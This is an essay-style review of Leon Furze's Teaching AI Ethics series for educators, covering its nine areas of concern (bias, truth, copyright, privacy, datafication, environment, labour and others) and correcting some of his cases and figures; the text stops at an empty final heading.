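# Leon Furze's Teaching AI Ethics series and its nine areas of concern

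## What the series is and how it has changed since 2023

Teaching AI Ethics is a series of free online articles for teachers about the ethical problems of artificial intelligence. Leon Furze, an Australian educator, started it as one blog post in January 2023, expanded it into nine articles that year, and rewrote all nine between 2025 and early 2026. Each article explains one problem, such as bias or copyright, using cases from the news, and includes questions that teachers of ordinary school subjects can ask their classes.

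Furze taught secondary English for fifteen years. He left the classroom at the end of 2022 to work as a consultant and write a doctorate at Deakin University on what AI means for teachers of writing. In *PhD Retrospective*, Furze writes that the doctorate officially began on 15 November 2022, fifteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He completed it in May 2026.

Most of the series concerns generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from large collections of data, usually called training data. For a chatbot such as ChatGPT, this data is largely writing. Furze's example is Common Crawl, a database of web pages spanning more than twelve years. During training, computers adjust billions of numerical settings until the system is good at predicting the next word in a text. The result is a large language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting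 the next word, each time taking into account the word it has just added.

Furze uses an iceberg to explain this to teachers. *Between Imperative and Panic*, an interview with him by McCaleb, Henriksen and colleagues (2025), describes training data and computation as below the waterline, the finished model as at the surface, and the chat window as the only part that users see. He told the interviewers that "a little bit of technical understanding goes a long way", because teachers who have it can work out for themselves why a model is biased or why it does not behave like a search engine.

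### The post of January 2023

Furze (2023) wrote *Teaching AI Ethics* on 26 January, just before Australian teachers went back to school for the first term since ChatGPT's release. Much of the discussion about the chatbot was about cheating, which Furze found too narrow. Schools he worked with were already more interested in how they could use the tools, and he had just published a popular post of practical ChatGPT tips. But he wrote that the technology had many flaws and that teachers had a responsibility to discuss its ethics with students. No school subject covered AI, and since AI already affected most of life, he proposed that every subject should cover part of it.

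He named nine areas of concern:

- Bias: models learn from data full of prejudice and gaps, and reproduce both.
- Environmental impact: devices need mined metals, and data centres consume energy and produce waste.
- Academic integrity and "truth": students may hand in a chatbot's writing as their own, and anyone can use one to spread falsehoods.
- Copyright: developers train models on artists' and writers' work without permission.
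- Privacy and security: companies and governments collect personal data, lose control of it, and use it for advertising and surveillance.
- Datafication: companies turn people's activities and traits into data that they can collect, analyse and sell.
- Affect recognition: vendors sell software that, they claim, identifies emotions from faces, voices or movement.
- Human labour: AI may replace workers, and it already depends on badly paid people who tag and rate the material from which models learn.
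- Power and hegemony: AI enriches those who already have most, and helps to keep up hegemony, the kind of dominance that works by making one group's norms seem natural, not by force.

The beginner level covered bias, environment and truth; the intermediate level covered copyright, privacy and datafication; and the advanced level covered affect recognition, human labour and power. Furze set the levels partly by how easily a teacher could find information on a topic and fit it into an existing curriculum, and partly by how difficult the concepts were. Environmental impact was beginner material because the media had covered it thoroughly and many curricula already included the climate crisis. Affect recognition was advanced because students need to know something about facial recognition and the psychology of emotion to discuss it.

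The two reasons sometimes conflict. A fifteen-year-old can understand underpaid work without new vocabulary, yet human labour was at the advanced level. Furze (2025) later explained in *Teaching AI Ethics 2025* that material on the topic had been comparatively hard to find.

### A teacher's selection

Furze drew the nine areas from his doctoral reading, which included Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, a critical book about the industry. On the series' index page, he describes them as the ones he had "identified as particularly important to education". The selection rests on his judgement of what teachers need rather than on an ethical theory. In 2025 he called having to stop at nine "an early red flag" about how complex the technology is. The areas also overlap. Furze discusses facial recognition's higher error rate on darker skin under privacy, though it is equally a case of bias, and he introduces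 power as a return to bias "with a more nuanced perspective".

Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, reviewed the 2023 articles in a short piece also titled *Teaching AI Ethics*. He thought them a pretty good set of resources but would have called them "Topics in AI Ethics". He saw them as a "grab-bag" of the most-discussed issues, without much on what people mean by ethics or how their ethical assumptions shape what they think important. The description is fair, since a school wondering whether a chatbot's help to a struggling reader justifies its energy use will find both considerations in Furze's articles but no method for weighing them. A semester course on ethics would need the material Downes found lacking, but a geography teacher with one lesson to spare can do more with a topic than with a theory.

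The January post contains a little moral philosophy, which is its weakest part. Furze took five principles of virtue ethics from the philosopher Terry Bynum, who had adapted them from Aristotle, and asked ChatGPT to simplify them for students. Bynum's first principle is that human flourishing is central to ethics. In ChatGPT's version, being happy and healthy "is important for doing the right thing". This is a different theory, because it treats flourishing as an aid to good behaviour rather than the point of ethics.

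Further down, Furze reprinted three sets of published principles for AI as they stood in January 2023, from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group, Google and the Australian government. All three overlap with his own list on fairness and privacy. The EU group also includes environmental wellbeing, as does the Australian government in a principle missing from Furze's copy. Otherwise the lists differ greatly, with developers' principles starting from the product and Furze mostly starting from the people outside the company whom it harms. The official lists describe qualities that a developer should build into a system or a process: safety, accountability, transparency and human oversight. Furze gives none of these an area of its own. Safety is the most noticeable omission, since all three lists include it; his post mentions the danger of AI escaping human control only through a book in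 the reading list, James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. None of the three official lists includes copyright, the people who label data, or the concentration of power in a few companies.

He suggested that students compare such lists and write their own. He also warned them about "ethics washing", a term modelled on greenwashing. He wrote that organisations do not necessarily follow the principles they publish, and that because these principles are often non-binding, enforcement requires laws.

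### Two editions, two books and a website

The post was popular enough that Furze wrote a full article on each area. By 27 March 2023, he had gathered the beginner articles on one page, *Teaching AI Ethics* (Furze, 2023). A page with the same title for the intermediate articles followed on 6 May, and the advanced articles were due to start a week later.

Furze now dates the first book to 2024, which is right for the edition on LibreTexts, an American library of free textbooks. Guhlin (2024), in *LinkShare*, a blog post of 2 June 2024, reproduced the announcement, in which Furze thanked Anna Mills and the LibreTexts team for publishing the collection. But some form of the book existed by 15 December 2023, when Furze (2023), in *Teaching AI Ethics*, a note for a website on AI in teaching, said that the posts had become an open-access eBook.

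The two books have different licences, which are easy to confuse. The first is under Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0, according to both LibreTexts' *Teaching AI Ethics* and the 2024 announcement. Anyone may copy and adapt the text if they credit the source and make no commercial use of it. The second book's BY-NC-SA 4.0 licence adds a "ShareAlike" condition, which requires anyone who publishes an adaptation to release it on the same terms. In *Teaching AI Ethics*, the launch post for the second book, Furze mentions both books in passing as if they shared the newer licence. A teacher who wants to adapt the first book should follow the licence shown on its LibreTexts pages.

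Furze announced the rewrite on 23 April 2025. The new articles came out between May 2025 and February 2026, much more slowly than the originals, while he was also finishing his thesis. The article on emotions dates from 28 January 2026. The one on power closed the series in early February, the same week as a companion piece in *Artefacts of the AI Resistance* (Furze, 2026). On 9 February he launched the second book, *Teaching AI Ethics: A Guide for Educators*, and a website, teachingaiethics.com. The site keeps the 2023 articles alongside the new ones, eighteen in all, and Furze still recommends the older case studies and teaching ideas.

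### What he redesigned, and why

Furze first dropped the levels into which he had sorted the nine issues. By 2025, he wrote, it had become clear that all nine were equally complex and equally worth studying, and that teachers could take them in any order. Part of his original reasoning also no longer applied, because public and academic discussion of these problems had grown a great deal in two years. He promised that the new edition would reflect that growth by reporting what had improved, including work on making models more energy-efficient.

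The "truth" area mostly shifted its emphasis from academic integrity towards misinformation and deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people). Furze described this as a broadening, but he had already mentioned fake news in the January 2023 post, and Furze (2025) says in *Teaching AI Ethics 2025* that his first full article on truth covered both misinformation and cheating. He changed the emphasis partly because most educators he spoke to were tired of arguing about cheating and wanted to act. Convincing fake pictures had also become trivial to make, and he doubted that a teacher could reliably detect AI writing.

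Only one area, affect recognition, got a new subject. It became "emotions and social chatbots", where social chatbots are those that their makers market as companions, friends or partners. Furze (2026) explains in *Teaching AI Ethics 2026* that in 2023 he worried mainly that companies were building AI to read people's emotions, but by 2026 he was "far more worried" that they were building it to influence them. He does not regard the older problem as solved, but anyone who wants to teach emotion recognition in detail has to go back to the 2023 article.

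Furze also changed the illustrations. He made those in the first edition with Midjourney, an AI image generator. Even the copyright section of the January post had one, a Melbourne skyline "in the style of picasso and van gogh", and in the caption he asked whether it was art and whether it was legal. For the new edition he used pictures from Better Images of AI, a collection that artists have licensed for free use. He cited the environmental impact of image generators and the copyright disputes around them, both concerns he was asking teachers to discuss. He says he still uses the generators but is "more conscious" of his use.

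### His stance on using AI

In the April 2025 announcement, Furze argues that the more widespread AI becomes, the more reason there is to discuss it with students. He disagrees with educators, some of them influential on social media, who say it is time to stop talking about AI ethics because the technology is already everywhere. He also thinks it is too simple to end the discussion by saying, "It's too unethical, I just can't use it," because most educators will encounter generative AI in their classrooms whether or not they agree with its use.

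Furze is not telling teachers that they must use AI. *Resist, Refuse, or Rationalise* (Furze, 2025) treated a range of positions as open to them, short of simply giving in. Later that year, *The Right to Resist* (Furze, 2025) discussed an open letter from educators who refuse to adopt generative AI, and answered critics who read such letters as attempts to ban it. In *PhD Retrospective Part 2*, from May 2026, Furze defended people's right to refuse AI entirely but said he would keep using it himself. His objection in the announcement therefore seems to be to refusal as a way to avoid discussing AI, since teachers can teach about it without using it.

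Furze's tone has sharpened since 2023. In December of that year he was telling audiences that "you can't stay up on that ethical high horse indefinitely", and he quoted with approval a seventeen-year-old who had asked everyone in a room whether they had come by car, then listed the ethical problems of driving. The comparison shows that people make such compromises daily, but it is a weaker argument for settling for them, since cars became safer and cleaner largely because governments forced manufacturers to change. Furze says his anger became more confident in early 2024, and by January 2025 he wanted teachers to stop blaming one another for using or not using AI and to direct their anger at the companies and at weak regulation.

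Furze also has a commercial interest. Schools and universities pay him for advice on using AI, and he describes his academic self and his consultant self as "two competing interests". His consulting work gives him some reason not to advise clients to go without AI, which may influence his view that rejecting it outright is too simple.

Furze's own use of generative AI has grown even as his criticism of it has sharpened. ChatGPT helped him organise the January 2023 post and fill gaps in his knowledge of other school subjects. Three years later he gave the two books to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which built and published the website in about an hour of semi-autonomous work before he edited and checked it. In *Brand new Teaching AI Ethics Website*, he promised subscribers a discussion of the ethics of using generative AI to build a site about AI ethics. In *Building Websites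 with Claude Code*, his account of the method, he added the warning "Buyer beware" after noticing that he had been talking about "conjuring" websites, the sort of magical language he had criticised in the past.

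## Bias, truth, copyright, privacy and datafication

Five of Furze's areas of concern deal with what models learn from and what they produce. In 2023 he could often give teachers only warnings and open questions, but by 2025 he could cite court judgments, a large fine and leaked code. Some of those cases have changed since he described them.

### Bias

In 2023 Furze illustrated bias mainly with predictive policing, in which US police forces use software to forecast where crime will happen and who will commit it. The software learns from police records, so a neighbourhood that officers have always watched closely looks more criminal in the data, and police send more officers there based on the forecast.

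In the 2025 article, which is about generative AI, Furze separates three kinds of bias. Data bias is in the training data itself. White, English-speaking men wrote a disproportionate share of the text, and most photographs labelled "CEO" show white men in suits. Model bias occurs when a model exaggerates or over-generalises those patterns. If 80 of every 100 CEO photographs in the training data show men, a model that draws men 80% of the time is repeating data bias, while one that draws them 98% of the time has added model bias. Human bias comes from the people involved, including the workers who label images and the developers who decide which languages to prioritise and what a model should refuse.

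A class can repeat Furze's best demonstration in minutes. He typed "photo of a CEO" into Midjourney and got stereotypes, while Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT often gave more varied results. Furze thinks the underlying models and data are probably very similar, and attributes the difference to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer adds to a user's request. The comparison alone cannot establish this, because the companies built their models separately and do not publish their data. But ChatGPT had rewritten his request as a description of "a poised East Asian woman" in a navy suit, which is good evidence for his explanation. Furze calls this sort of fix a "band-aid". It can also go wrong, as when Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis.

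Furze wrote in May 2025 that he knew of no successful research on mitigating "upstream" bias, the kind that enters through training data. That is too strong as a general statement. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang, Yatskar and colleagues (2018) studied software that works out whom a pronoun refers to and found that it tended to link "he" to doctors and "she" to nurses. They added copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped and used word representations adjusted to reduce gender bias. Together, these changes removed the bias on their test with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. But this was a small system with one task, and gender is unusually easy to swap. Culture and social class can't be swapped mechanically in text drawn from a large part of the web.

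Furze's 2023 article described BLOOM, a large open language model whose developers chose its training text, in 46 languages, partly to avoid biased sources. He thought then that it was not yet clear whether they had removed the bias, and that BLOOM was too weak to displace GPT. A teacher can safely say that careful work on training data reduces particular biases, but Furze is right to doubt the much larger claim that it can remove bias in general.

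### Truth

In 2023 Furze was already writing about hallucination, in which a model makes things up, and about people who use models dishonestly. He illustrated the latter with research by Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory on how propagandists could use language models to produce false news cheaply and in bulk. By 2025 cheating had become one part of a longer argument about whether anyone can still verify what they read and see, or the work they mark.

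Furze writes that language models are "incapable of truth" by design. He argues that training gives a model rules for producing language but no grounding in facts, so the same process produces both true and false sentences. On this view, hallucination is "a feature, not a bug". Web searches and access to documents reduce hallucination but do not eliminate it, and they may make matters worse by adding citations that look credible.

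He also suggests that hallucination is rising outside the laboratory. His evidence includes Damien Charlotin's database of legal cases in which someone appears to have cited material invented by AI. But that count can grow simply because more lawyers use chatbots, so a fixed test is more informative. OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports results from one. On a set of short factual questions, the company's older o4-mini model answered 75% wrongly, against 26% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model got slightly fewer questions right, so it did not know more. It made fewer errors because it declined to answer about half the questions, while the older model almost always guessed. OpenAI says most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", which encourages developers to build models that guess. Developers can therefore partly control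 how much their models hallucinate.

Errors are still common. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

Mathematics is the hardest case for Furze's claim that language models are "incapable of truth". In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Scott Aaronson describes it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. If Furze's claim means that a language model cannot produce new and true statements, it is false. The claim holds on a weaker reading, that readers cannot judge from a model's fluency whether a statement is true.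 No program like Lean exists for most of what students ask a chatbot, so they need another way to check the answers.

Pictures and video raise the same difficulty. Furze made an online game in which players sort real images from fake ones. Educators in his sessions score 5 or 6 out of 10 on average, barely better than guessing. He welcomes C2PA, a standard for attaching a record of origin to a file, but points out that people who make harmful deepfakes can use open-source tools that attach no such record.

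He also writes that 99% of deepfakes online are nonconsensual and explicit, and that 98% of those show women. The figures probably come from *2023 State of Deepfakes*, by the consumer-security website Home Security Heroes. If so, he has swapped them, because the report found that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and 99% of the people targeted in those were women. The swap hardly matters. Furze also applies the report's 2023 figures for videos to images two years later, but his point that this is mostly abuse of women still holds.

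Since neither software nor a teacher's eye can reliably identify AI writing, Furze wants schools to spend less effort on catching students. He recommends postplagiarism, a framework by the academic integrity researcher Sarah Elaine Eaton. Its six tenets are:

- Writing by humans and AI together will become normal, and trying to separate the two is pointless.
- AI enhances human creativity and does not threaten it.
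- Language barriers will disappear.
- People can hand over control of their writing to AI but not responsibility for it.
- Attribution remains important.
- Historical definitions of plagiarism no longer apply.

Some of these are forecasts and others are rules of conduct, and Furze mostly values the rules, especially those on transparency and accountability. A school can hold students responsible for every claim they submit without believing that language barriers will disappear. The forecasts are less well supported. Furze's own copyright article describes authors competing with systems trained on their books, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI does not threaten creativity. He also still wants to establish who did the work, and considers supervised assessment without technology the most secure kind, though he expects wearable devices to weaken it.

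### Copyright

Furze's main case in 2023 was *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic that raised the question of who owns AI output. Its author, Kris Kashtanova, made the pictures with Midjourney. The US Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement of the images but not the images themselves, because it decided that Midjourney, not a human, had produced them. By November 2025 the courts had begun to rule on whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, and Furze made that question the centre of the new article.

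His case study is Getty Images v. Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, sued in January 2023, accusing Stability of copying 12 million of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) says the original claim challenged almost everything Stability did, from training the model to the images it generated. Little of that claim reached judgment. Stability's witnesses testified that the training had run on Amazon servers in the United States, where UK copyright law does not apply, and Getty dropped the training claim during the trial in London. Getty also dropped its claim about the generated images after the prompts that produced them had been blocked, according to BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*.

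Getty's remaining copyright argument relied on a UK law against importing an "article" that is an "infringing copy". Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) explains that the court had to decide whether an AI model could be one. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it "does not store or reproduce" Getty's works. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over generated images that included its watermark. The judgment did not settle whether training a model in Britain on copyrighted pictures would be lawful.

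Furze objects that a scientific consensus is growing that models do store their training data. Six months earlier, he had told schools nearly the opposite in *The "Privacy" Discourse Policing AI in Schools* (Furze, 2025), where he wrote that training disperses a document so thoroughly that its original wording "cannot be reconstructed", unless the same text appears thousands of times. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to recover 350,000 of the most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and got close copies of about a hundred. Models do memorise some of their training data, but they are much less likely to reproduce a picture or document that appears in it only once.

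In the United States, the question is mostly whether training counts as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Furze's main example is a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic. The judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library from millions of pirated ones was not, and in August 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Furze concludes that how a company gets its data may matter more than whether the data is copyrighted.

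Whether training is fair use also depends on what the company builds. On 29 September 2026 a US appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a competing search tool on case summaries from the legal database Westlaw. The court held that this was not fair use, but distinguished the tool from generative AI. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (*The Rio Times*, 2026) compares this with two California rulings of June 2025 that favoured AI companies, though the judge in one added that such copying will often be illegal. It also reports that the Anthropic settlement received final approval in July 2026. A settlement binds only its parties, and the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance,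 2026). Furze wrote in 2025 that "we still don't know" whether training on copyrighted works is legal. That was true of generative AI in general and remains so a year later, because courts have answered only narrower questions.

Furze also discusses the "creator's dilemma". Under US law, an artist generally cannot copyright what an AI system generates, yet a developer may be able to train that system on the artist's work. Furze calls this an impossible situation because artists who withhold their work may fall behind as AI becomes part of ordinary software, while those who don't help to train their replacements. Training one's replacement is a real problem, but the claim about falling behind is less convincing, because an artist can refuse to supply training data and still use AI tools. By Furze's own account, the Copyright Office also protects work in which AI only assisted and a human determined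 enough of the expression. The situation is unfair mainly because developers use artists' work without consent or payment, and allowing copyright in AI images would not change that.

### Privacy and datafication

Furze's infographic does not separate privacy from datafication well. It links privacy to "personal data collection and surveillance" and datafication to "data privacy and exploitation". In *Datafication*, Mejias and Couldry (2019) define the term more clearly as two processes together: turning human life into data by quantifying it, and generating value from the result. Privacy is about who may know something about a person, while datafication raises the earlier question of whether to turn that part of the person's life into data at all.

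Learning management systems, the websites through which schools set and collect work, raise problems of both privacy and datafication. Furze lists what systems such as Canvas and Google Classroom record, including logins, clicks and time spent on each task. If the company passes a student's record to an advertiser, that is a privacy problem. Even if the record is secure and only her teacher sees it, software may use her clicks to predict that she is "at risk" of failing. Her teacher may then start to treat her as a weak student, though she may just have read the chapter on paper. Furze adds that such predictions are less accurate for racial and linguistic minorities, so better security would not make the label fair.

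In 2023, Furze illustrated datafication with a study of 50 popular educational iPhone apps, which found that 98% collected user data. He warned that Atlas VPN, the company behind the study, sold privacy software. The study also relied on App Store privacy labels, which developers fill in themselves. In 2025, he turned to people's conversations with chatbots. A user had found references to advertising in a test version of ChatGPT's Android app, and Furze asked whether a chatbot would start recommending universities that had paid for placement.

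He was right that advertisements were coming. Adnkronos' *ChatGPT Ads arriva in Europa* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended them to free users in 31 European countries in August 2026, after six months of tests in the United States. The rollout does not show that advertisers influence the chatbot's advice, which was his more serious worry. Students could test this by comparing the chatbot's answers to the same question with and without advertisements.

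The privacy articles changed in a similar way. In 2023 Furze was mostly concerned with developers scraping people's data from the web without their consent. His example was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scandal but whom ChatGPT described as guilty in it. By 2025 Furze was more concerned with the information people share themselves, under what he calls an "illusion of privacy". OpenAI had disclosed that it scans conversations and refers some threatening ones to the police. Users of Meta's AI app had published medical and legal questions to a public feed through a confusing "Share" button. Meta had also announced that it would use AI conversations to target advertising. Furze dates all three events to 2024, but they happened in 2025, so teachers who use them will need to correct the year.

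Furze also discusses DeepSeek, a Chinese company that stores its chatbot's data in China, where the government can demand it. Several countries restricted or investigated the app in 2025. Another of his cases is Meta's camera glasses, which send pictures to the company for processing, including pictures of passers-by who have not consented, even if the wearer has.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Furze's main privacy case has since collapsed. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without establishing a legal basis, had failed to report a data breach properly and had not checked users' ages. A court had suspended the fine by the time Furze presented the case as a model of enforcement and wrote that the GDPR gives Europeans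 "clear rights and enforcement mechanisms".

On 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court annulled the fine that Italy's regulator, the Garante, had imposed on OpenAI (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, when a company handles data across several EU countries, the regulator in the country of its main European office is in charge. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so Italy was entitled to open its case in January 2024. But Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February, nine months before the Garante decided on the fine, and the judge held that Italy should then have handed the case to Ireland. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were already complete by February, but the judge found no legal basis for this distinction.

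The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and never decided whether the training was lawful, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* notes, so the ruling did not clear the company. Legal scholars have since disputed the court's reasoning. *Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that the ruling opens a gap in enforcement during a product's launch. The Garante's emergency order of March 2023 had a quicker effect, temporarily barring OpenAI from processing Italians' data. On 11 April the Garante agreed to end the ban if the company made a list of changes, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. For a legal studies class, the case is now more useful as a lesson in who has the power to enforce a right.

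### Privacy as a sales argument

In his May 2025 article on privacy in schools, Furze argued that technology companies use privacy to tie schools to their products. Microsoft presents Copilot as the responsible choice because it works within a school's existing security settings, and Google makes similar promises for Gemini. School leaders then forbid everything else. Teachers who find ChatGPT or Claude better for a task use it secretly on their own devices, and colleagues stop learning from one another. Furze advises schools to ask "Safer than what? Safe from whom?" and to request evidence.

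Furze is right that a promise in a brochure proves little. Ad Valvas' *Microsoft 365's AI assistant compromises user privacy* reports that SURF, the IT organisation of Dutch universities and research institutions, once advised its members against Copilot on privacy grounds. But Furze plays down a difference between products. He wrote that many models, including Gemini, do not keep users' data for training by default. His later articles are more cautious, noting that Google's reviewers may read Gemini conversations and that OpenAI gives its education customers guarantees that most students do not have. A school account can therefore offer real protection, even if the vendor also uses it to sell subscriptions.

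He also doubts that lesson plans are sensitive enough to justify dictating which tools teachers use. Sparks (2026) complicates this with an example in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*. One teacher uploads reading exercises for a group with a type of dyslexia, a student uploads an essay about a family fight on holiday, and another teacher asks for help with a letter to a child whose parents are divorcing. None of these uploads names a child, but together they may identify one. Researchers have shown that AI can re-identify people from anonymised data, though Sparks notes that they have not yet shown this with student data.

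Sparks mainly reports on an agreement that addresses part of Furze's complaint. In September 2026 Microsoft accepted legally binding privacy terms negotiated with a teacher-training academy backed by the American Federation of Teachers, a union. Microsoft may not train models on information from students or teachers, with an exception for some safety data. Schools may export their data, which eases Furze's concern about the difficulty of switching providers. But Anthropic and OpenAI had not signed when the agreement was announced, so for the time being Microsoft also had a better privacy argument for Copilot.

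## Environment, human labour, emotions and power

The other four areas of concern are about how AI harms people and places, and who controls it. Furze has good evidence that AI has harmed particular people. He is less reliable on how much harm it does and how often, and several of his figures need correcting.

### Environment

Furze takes his account of environmental harm from Kate Crawford, whose *Atlas of AI* compares the industry to mining. The comparison is partly literal, because phones, batteries and chips need lithium, cobalt, copper and rare earths, and mining these erodes soil, pollutes water and displaces communities. Crawford also uses mining as an analogy for how companies extract personal data and refine it in data centres that need large amounts of electricity and cooling water. In his 2025 article, Furze points out that Crawford means all AI, including the systems that recommend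 films on Netflix; generative AI was not yet the biggest part of the problem.

Furze's main example in 2023 was the carbon emitted by training. He wrote that training a single large language model could emit as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. That estimate, made by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum in 2019, was for an automated search that trained many versions of a model to find the best design. An ordinary training run emitted far less. Furze also mislabelled their figures, which were in pounds of carbon dioxide, as kilograms. Because of these errors, teachers who still use the 2023 article should leave this example out.

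The 2025 article separates training from use. For training, Furze uses the figure for GPT-3 because OpenAI stopped publishing such details for later models. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about what 120 American homes use in a year. Use probably consumes more energy in total. *AI and Environmental Sustainability*, from Jisc, the British agency for technology in education, cites a United Nations University estimate that running models takes 80-90% of AI's energy.

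Furze disputes the claim that ChatGPT consumes 500ml of water per prompt. He argues that outsiders derived such estimates from older models and that the true figure could be higher or lower. Companies have since published figures that support his doubts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and about a third of a millilitre of water. Google then put a median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26ml. Mistral, a French developer, reported 45ml for a page-long answer.

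These figures measure different things. Google counted the water that cools its data centres but not the water used to generate their electricity, whereas Mistral assessed the whole life cycle. Altman did not explain his method. But even Mistral's figure is less than a tenth of 500ml.

Furze is less careful with his own statistic that data centres consume "3-4% of all US energy", where he should have written "electricity". Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. Electricity is only about a fifth of US energy use, so data centres' share of all energy was nearer 1%. The figure also covers every kind of data centre, and Jisc cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI's share of their electricity use will double from 20% to 40% by 2030. Their total use is growing too, and *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI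 Data Centers* (2026) attributes a surge in US electricity demand to the expansion of AI data centres.

Furze relies on one study for the energy used in running AI models. In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) measured the electricity that 88 models used across ten tasks. They gave each model 1,000 inputs from each test dataset and repeated every run ten times. On average, 1,000 text classifications, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, took 0.002 kilowatt-hours, generating 1,000 texts took 0.047, and generating 1,000 images took 2.9. Charging a smartphone takes 0.022 kilowatt-hours. They also compared specialised and general-purpose models on the same task. One small model built to judge sentiment emitted 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 queries, while the general-purpose BLOOMz-7B emitted 4.67 grams, nearly fifteen times as much.

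Furze rightly warns readers not to apply these numbers to current chatbots. The largest general-purpose model in the main tests had 11 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), and the text generators added only ten tokens (words or parts of words) per query, so the figures are too low for a modern chatbot's long answers. But Luccioni and colleagues also ran queries one at a time, which uses more energy per query than processing many together, as commercial services do. They also cite an earlier measurement of the much larger BLOOM model, at about 4 watt-hours per query. This is about 17 times Google's figure for Gemini, so the age of a measurement can matter as much as the size of the model.

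Furze concludes from the study that generative AI uses far more energy than older tools that may suit a job better. He asks whether a school needs ChatGPT to analyse a parent survey. The ratio supports his point, but both amounts of energy are small. At Google's figure, a teacher would have to send more than 90 prompts to use as much electricity as one phone charge. Furze accepts that one person's chatbot use may take less energy than an hour of Netflix, but his question is about whole school systems, such as Estonia's. A school that wants to cut its own use should look first at what kind of content it generates, because one short AI video can take as much electricity as hundreds of AI images, according to the UN report that Jisc quotes.

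### Human labour

In January 2023 Furze called AI and labour a "two sided coin". People feared that machines would replace workers, now including lawyers and financial staff, while AI already depends on dangerous, badly paid work. His full article that May mentioned job loss only in a remark that data workers may be helping to build their own replacements. It was mostly about "ghost work", Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri's term for the hidden human labour behind apparently automatic systems.

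The 2026 article describes that labour in more detail. Some workers label data, for example by tagging images. Others moderate violent and abusive content, rate a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones, or write sample conversations.

Furze's main case in both editions is Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Nairobi that markets itself as an "ethical AI" business. From November 2021, OpenAI paid Sama to label descriptions of child abuse, murder, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could build a filter for them. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Several of the roughly three dozen labellers described lasting psychological harm.

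Furze writes that OpenAI believed it was paying the workers $12.50 an hour, and asks where the money went. *Time* had already answered much of this question. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set the $12.50 rate, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. *Time* also reported that the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama was therefore paying people who spent their days reading about child abuse roughly the legal minimum for ordinary office work. This is a stronger complaint than the gap between Kenyan and American wages.

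The lawsuits in Kenya concern moderators of Facebook posts. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022. He accused them of exploiting workers, withholding wages and obstructing a union. Meta replied that, as an American company, it was outside the Kenyan courts' jurisdiction. A judge rejected this argument in February 2023. The Court of Appeal also rejected it in September 2024 and allowed the case to go to trial. Furze's 2026 article records no later decision on whether Meta wronged its moderators.

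Furze adds that more than 140 moderators in "the lawsuit" had been diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that they were among 185 moderators who had brought a separate case. The diagnoses are evidence of serious harm, but they cannot show how common that harm is among moderators in general, because people who sue over an injury are more likely to have one.

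He also argues that companies move when workers organise. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, closed in Kenya in March 2024, and Furze links this to organising there. But it left Nigeria and Pakistan on the same day, and he gives no evidence of why it left. His general argument draws on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, many readers will find the book an overwrought attack on capitalism, but its evidence is still worth studying.

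Job loss is almost absent from the 2026 article and now appears mainly in a history question about how earlier technological revolutions affected workers. In the article on power, Furze treats the claim that AI will replace workers unless they adapt as ideology that helps companies sell AI. The claim may well help them, but it could still be correct. Job loss is the part of the labour topic that students choosing a course or a career are most likely to ask about, and the January 2023 post is more useful to them.

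### Emotions and social chatbots

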